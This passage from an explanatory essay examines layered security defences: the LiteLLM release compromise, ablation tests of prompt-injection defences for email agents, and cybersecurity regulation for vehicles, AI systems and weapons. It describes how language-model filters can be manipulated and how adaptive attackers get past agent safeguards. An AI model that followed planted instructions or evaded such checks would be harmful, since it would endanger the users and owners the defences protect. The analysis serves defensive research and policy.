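### One key behind several controls

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new measures: a private repository for releases, signed images, version tags that nobody could change, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. On 21 October 2026 the rebuilt process built, signed and published another malicious version.

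On the day of the attack, LiteLLM (2026) wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". It later warned that parts of that post were inaccurate, and its full analysis describes something much closer to a common cause. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the chain:

1. In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system. The team noticed but never revoked that key.
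2. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker extracted similar tokens for two engineers.
4. The attacker triggered the malicious release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could release an update. Two-person approval should stop a single dishonest or careless employee, but the same intruder gave both approvals. The signature was also valid, because the genuine process had produced it.

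PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore any version less than three days old. This would probably have protected many users in both attacks, because PyPI quarantined the malicious files within three hours each time. The delay makes use of what other people have discovered about a file since its release, which a signature check does not take into account. It also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that, like Trivy, finds known vulnerabilities.

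### Layers that cause their own failures

LiteLLM's records also contain two more ordinary examples, neither of which needed an attacker. In March 2026 the company found that some guardrails, which check what goes into and out of a model, could copy users' access keys into logs, where anyone allowed to read the logs could see them. In September, code meant to hide credentials made a record roughly double in size each time the software retried a failed request, which repeatedly crashed one customer's system during a database outage.

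A filter that is itself a language model gives the attacker a second system to manipulate. If the filter can only block messages, manipulating it leaves the owner no worse off than having no filter, except that it may block genuine messages. If it can rewrite messages, use tools or read private files, a manipulated filter can do damage itself. Owners can also lose protection if they add a filter and then drop another safeguard, such as a limit on payments. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on which attacks the old safeguard stopped that the filter misses.

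### Removing one layer at a time

The most direct way to find out what a layer contributes is to run the same attacks with and without it, as Costa and colleagues did for FIDES. Hiding untrusted text from the planning model stopped most injections, but the policy checks stopped all of them even when the text wasn't hidden.

The test therefore can't show whether hiding the text adds any security to the checks. To measure that, the researchers would need attacks that can get past the checks.

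Progent offers better evidence that two layers can work together. It let through about one in 16 of the attacks that had beaten the hardened Meta-SecAlign model, compared with about one in 40 on GPT-4o, which had not been hardened in training. This difference would be expected if attacks that get past hardening are also harder for Progent to stop. However, the models differ in other ways, and the one in 16 amounts to only two or three attacks.

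Persistent attackers reduce the benefit of added safeguards. When Claude Opus 4.6 was operating a computer, an attacker with 200 attempts still got past Anthropic's safeguards in most scenarios.

DARPA's HACMS programme ran a more demanding test, in which its engineers gave the attackers access to the helicopter's camera software. This tested the inner layer directly. When attackers start from outside, a strong first layer often stops every attack, so nobody learns whether the inner layer works.

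### What makes two layers different

Layers differ in kind when the attacker needs separate achievements to beat them. The failures above suggest what to look for.

If two layers use separate information, one false input can't mislead both. A geofence that relies on satellite position can fail along with the navigation software when that position is false. If the layers use separate mechanisms, one trick doesn't work on both. The same wording in an email may mislead two language models, even if different companies trained them, but code that compares addresses doesn't interpret the wording. If the layers have separate privileges, whoever takes over one can't switch off the other. LiteLLM's release controls used different mechanisms, but the owner's account gave access to several of them.

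Bulusu, in *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, adds that layers should cover different kinds of attack. Two layers may fail independently and still leave the system open to an attack that neither was built to stop, such as the delayed lidar data described earlier.

The table applies these criteria to some pairs of layers on the delivery drone and the email agent:

| Pair of layers | Separate information | Separate mechanisms | Separate privileges |
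|---|---|---|---|
| Drone: two identical satellite receivers | No | No | Not if they feed the same computer |
| Drone: a satellite-based geofence and a check of satellite position against the camera | Partly, since only the check uses the camera | Yes | Not if both run on the flight computer |
| Drone: satellite navigation and a landing controller on its own chip, with its own height sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
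| Email agent: a hardened model and a filter built from a similar model | No | No | Yes, if they run separately |
| Email agent: a hardened model and a list of permitted recipients in ordinary code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't edit the list |
| Email agent: a payment rule and the owner's approval | Not if both rely on the same bill | Yes | Yes |

Moving the landing controller to separate hardware would protect the drone more than adding a third receiver would. The controller needs only the drone's height, so a false position can't mislead it.

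The email agent's weakest point is the information it relies on. If a bill contains false bank details, the model, the filter and the owner may all accept them. By phoning the supplier on a number they already had, the owner can check the details against information the attacker didn't write. A daily spending limit at the bank also helps, because it applies whether or not the bill is genuine.

### Measuring the gain

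Published tests usually give one success rate for each defence. To find out how much layering helps, testers would also have to record which layers missed each attack. Three layers can be switched on or off in eight combinations, and running the same attacks on all eight would show how much protection each layer adds to the others.

Testers can check for independence with fewer attempts by collecting attacks that have beaten one layer and trying them on the next. The layers at the start of this section each miss 10% of attacks. Of 100 attacks that get past one layer, about ten should get past another if the layers are independent. If 5% of all attacks get past both layers for a shared reason, about 53 should, and a difference that large is easy to detect. Finding the 100 attacks would take roughly 1,000 attempts, while confirming a combined success rate of 0.1% directly would take around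 3,000 attempts without a single success.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. This applies more to passenger aircraft than to today's email agents, whose layers still fail often enough to measure.

A fixed set of attacks would make the defence look stronger than it is, so testers also need adaptive attackers to attack the complete system and then versions with one layer removed. If removing a layer barely changes the number of attempts or the resources needed for a successful attack, that layer adds little protection against adaptive attackers, even if it blocks many ordinary ones.

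## Can regulators require protection that can be checked?

Few people who buy a car or an email agent can test its layers of protection by attacking it. The law can require the manufacturer to provide evidence of how well they work, but people disagree about what kind of evidence it should require.

Supporters of process rules want to require manufacturers to manage security continuously by looking for threats, choosing measures against them, watching for new attacks and fixing weaknesses. The best argument for this approach is that attacks change faster than laws. A 2021 law listing the attacks a product must resist would have left out prompt injection, which got its name in 2022, but a duty to keep looking for new threats would have covered it.

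A company can follow such a process and still sell a vulnerable product, so others want regulators to require measured resistance to attack. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* argues, "Policies describe intent. Testing produces evidence." Synack sells security tests, but research on agents supports its point. Filters with perfect scores against known attacks have failed against attackers who adapted. However, a legal pass mark would be hard to set, because the results in the same research depended heavily on who attacked and how long they kept trying.

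Other critics fear that any specific requirement will go out of date, or will force manufacturers to use technology that isn't ready.

### UN Regulation 155

The most developed process rule, *UN Regulation No. 155*, covers cars, lorries, motorcycles and trailers with at least one electronic control unit. Its current text is in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025). In the EU, it has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a web page by the UK's approval authority, VCA.

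A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, valid for up to three years, and an approval for each type of vehicle. The management system is the manufacturer's set of procedures for handling attacks, from the design of a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. VCA calls the regulation "audit based" because assessors examine the management system and interview the people involved.

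An annex to the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, with measures against them. Two of the threats, unnecessary open internet ports and ways around network separation, match the weaknesses behind the Jeep takeover. The manufacturer must adopt every listed measure that is relevant to the risks it has identified, or justify a substitute. This usually produces several layers of protection, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to check whether they could fail together.

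Most manufacturers show compliance with ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for security engineering in road vehicles. For each part of the vehicle that matters, engineers identify possible attacks and rate the risk of each based on how feasible it is and how much harm it could do. They then decide whether to reduce or accept the risk, set security goals, and test the measures they have chosen. The regulation doesn't require the standard, but VCA notes that the two correspond closely.

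### From spoofed satellite signals to a certificate

One entry in the annex concerns forged satellite-navigation messages. The listed measure is that the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. Italy's approval authority explains how it checks such requirements in the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). Under those criteria, a manufacturer of a self-driving car would deal with this entry roughly as follows:

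1. The manufacturer includes satellite spoofing in its risk assessment and rates it. It can rate a listed threat "not relevant", but must explain why.
2. It chooses a measure. A car that relies on unauthenticated civilian GPS cannot do what the annex describes. The manufacturer might instead compare the satellite position with other sensors, and argue that this is an appropriate substitute.
3. It tests the measure and records the result.
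4. The assessors spend up to three days reviewing documents and up to three days on site. They then have up to two days to repeat some of the manufacturer's tests on a vehicle or its parts.
5. They give each requirement a score of 0, 1 or 2. The vehicle passes if no score is 0, the average is at least 1.7 and the repeated tests are satisfactory.

Since zeros are not allowed, an average of 1.7 means at least 70% of the requirements score 2 and the rest score 1. The assessment team can be as small as two people.

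Suppose the manufacturer's test feeds the car a false position 50 metres away, the car rejects it, and the assessors repeat the test with the same result. They have good evidence that the measure stops a sudden jump, but they don't know whether it would stop FusionRipper, which begins with a much smaller error. The assessors choose their tests mainly from the risks in the manufacturer's risk assessment, so if the manufacturer didn't think of that attack, they probably won't test for it. Even a car that used Galileo's authenticated signals could pass an authenticity test and still accept genuine signals that an attacker had delayed.

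The manufacturer must test its measures before approval. The Italian ministry mentions penetration testing as one suitable method. In such a test, hired attackers look for a way in. But the regulation sets no minimum for the attackers' skill, time or knowledge, and no maximum for their success rate. The manufacturer must also report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its measures still work. The authority can demand improvements or withdraw the certificate.

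The satellite entry has also caused a dispute about fixed requirements. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), an expert from SAE International, which writes engineering standards, objected to the regulation naming authentication of satellite messages before manufacturers had widely deployed it. The British expert replied that the regulation doesn't mandate any technology. The SAE expert agreed, but said that examples can become requirements in practice, and that this had already happened to one parts supplier. GlobalAutoRegs records that UN members revised the spoofing examples later that year, but satellite messages are still among them.

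Removing such examples would give manufacturers more freedom but leave assessors with less to check. Assessors already have this problem with machine learning, because the annex has no entry for poisoned training data or for signs designed to mislead a car's camera. A manufacturer must still consider any other relevant risk, but an assessor can't use the annex to show that the manufacturer overlooked one of these.

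Driverless cars have exposed further gaps in the regulation. In April 2026 the UK pointed out that it covers risks from a manufacturer's suppliers but not from companies that operate its vehicles. An attacker who broke into a robotaxi operator's computers might send commands that the cars accept as genuine. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a question from Germany about who keeps vehicles safe if their manufacturer goes out of business. Five countries want the same authority to issue both of a manufacturer's approvals, so that one body has all the information.

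### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 is broader than the vehicle rule but much less specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of ready-made models, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. However, the wording quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires these measures only "where appropriate". The article doesn't mention prompt injection, although a planted instruction would probably count as an input designed to make the model err.

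The requirement does not apply yet. After the 2026 amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An ordinary email agent is not high-risk unless someone uses it for a listed purpose. Driverless cars fall under vehicle law, so Article 15 won't apply to them directly either.

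The European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, adds that technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. This lets the law cover very different products, but a developer and a regulator could disagree about what is appropriate and have no agreed measurement to settle it. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions and want researchers to help develop the standards and benchmarks.

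They also distinguish resistance to attack from robustness to ordinary changes in data. A camera system may work well in fog that was absent from its training data but fail when an attacker puts a sticker on a road sign. A report on robustness to ordinary changes therefore can't replace a test of resistance to attack.

*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an unofficial checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests what the evidence could look like. Its yes-or-no items include whether the developer has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests. Such a list is useful for finding missing documents, but a developer could tick the testing item after a weak test.

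Article 55 of the Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. It sets no minimum strength for the attackers, and it concerns large-scale risks from the model, so a developer could comply without testing every agent that other companies build on that model.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It leaves out cars, which come under the vehicle rules, and products made only for defence. One part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026 and requires manufacturers to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They report through a platform described in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The platform opened on the day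 the requirement took effect, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an unofficial guide.

The other duties, including the assessment that new products must pass before sale, start on 11 December 2027. In *Get Ready* (2026), its advice to clients, the law firm Skadden expects the reporting duty alone to increase pressure on companies to fix vulnerabilities.

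The later duties include protecting products against unauthorised access and limiting the damage from an incident. A company that put the same encryption key in every robot, as Unitree did, would struggle to meet the first duty. Manufacturers must also test their products regularly, but they don't have to test them against an adaptive attacker. For most products, they can do the final assessment themselves.

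The reporting duty produces evidence about real attacks, whereas most of the other rules produce evidence about preparations. It may work less well for agents. A stolen inbox could count as a severe incident, but it is less clear whether developers must report a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions as a vulnerability.

### Voluntary baselines

ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI, EN 304 223, which grew out of a British code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. The standard requires developers to model threats, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and to give a system only the permissions it needs. It also requires them to test the system before release, but only recommends using independent testers. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, but it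 distinguishes requirements from recommendations, so a customer can check a supplier's claims point by point.

NIST's work on agents is less settled and, like the guidance from the six security agencies, advisory. NIST has been adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions planned for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 CAISI, which is part of NIST, asked the public how to secure agents and measure their security, and a month later it announced an initiative on agent standards. In CAISI's experiments, attacks written for a particular model did far better than older attacks, which is the best argument for including adaptive tests.

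| Rule | Binding | Several layers | Adaptive test | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes | All relevant measures from a list, or substitutes | Not required | Risk assessment, audit and sampled vehicle tests |
| AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures to prevent, detect and respond, where appropriate | Not specified | Technical documentation |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting now, the rest from December 2027 | No set number | Not required | Incident reports and a technical file, often self-assessed |
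| ETSI baseline | No | Measures throughout the system's life | Testing required, independent testers recommended | The company's own records |
| NIST's work on agents | No | A catalogue from which organisations choose | Used in research, not required | None required |

### Weapons

The weakest international rule covers autonomous weapons, where manipulation could do the most harm. In 2019, states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, adopted 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under principle (f), states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including cyber security "against hacking or data spoofing". They should also consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapons.

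The principle isn't legally binding, sets no test and requires no evidence. A state can satisfy it by considering safeguards and deciding against them. The states later gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a stricter text.

Some states have stricter rules of their own. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2023, required tests showing that autonomous weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. None of the civilian rules in the table requires as much. But the department runs those tests itself and rarely publishes the results, so other countries have to trust its claims about them.

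Outside verification would be much harder for military drones than for cars. A carmaker can show an assessor its designs in confidence, but a state that showed a rival how its drones authenticate commands would help the rival attack them. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell what software a drone runs by looking at it, and an update can change the software the day after an inspection. States could still agree on less revealing evidence. For example, they could describe their testing procedures or demonstrate that a drone lands safely when it loses its satellite signal, although a demonstration would show only that one drone behaved well on one day.

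### Showing that a rule reduces attacks

Public enforcement findings are scarce. Article 15 doesn't apply yet, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has only just begun. Authorities that apply UN Regulation 155 share their methods and approvals through a secure database, and the regulation doesn't require them to publish audit scores, refusals or withdrawn certificates. Some older models left the market because of the regulation. Porsche, for example, stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because updating the car's electronics to comply would have cost too much. Nobody has shown that the Macan's replacement is harder to attack.

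Confirmed attacks on cars are too rare for counts before and after the rule to show whether it worked. Suppose a country averages four confirmed attacks a year and attacks occur independently. If the rule did nothing, about 24% of years would still have two or fewer, which could look like success. If the rule halved the average to two, about 14% of years would still have four or more, which could look like failure.

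The new EU reports will cover far more products, but at first the totals will probably rise because companies now have to report. The share of products affected and the time taken to fix a flaw would be more useful measures than the totals, but researchers will need published totals to calculate them. Even officials may receive some reports late, since a national response team can, in exceptional cases, delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries, according to the European Commission.

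Tests could show more clearly whether the rule works. Independent attackers could buy cars approved under the full rule and comparable models from the same manufacturers that were approved earlier, when more exceptions applied. With the same budget, time and technical documents for each car, they would try to reach its steering or falsify its position. If the newer cars took much more effort to compromise, and the difference was larger than between similar older and newer models in countries without the rule, that would be good evidence that the rule works. The comparison with other countries is needed because cars' electronics improve even without the rule, but it would have to exclude models that manufacturers build to the same design for every market.

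Regulators could run a smaller version themselves by keeping some of their tests secret. In Italy, they might use one of the two days to test an attack that isn't in the manufacturer's documents. A failure would show that the manufacturer's risk assessment had missed something, and results over several years would show whether manufacturers were getting better at anticipating attacks.
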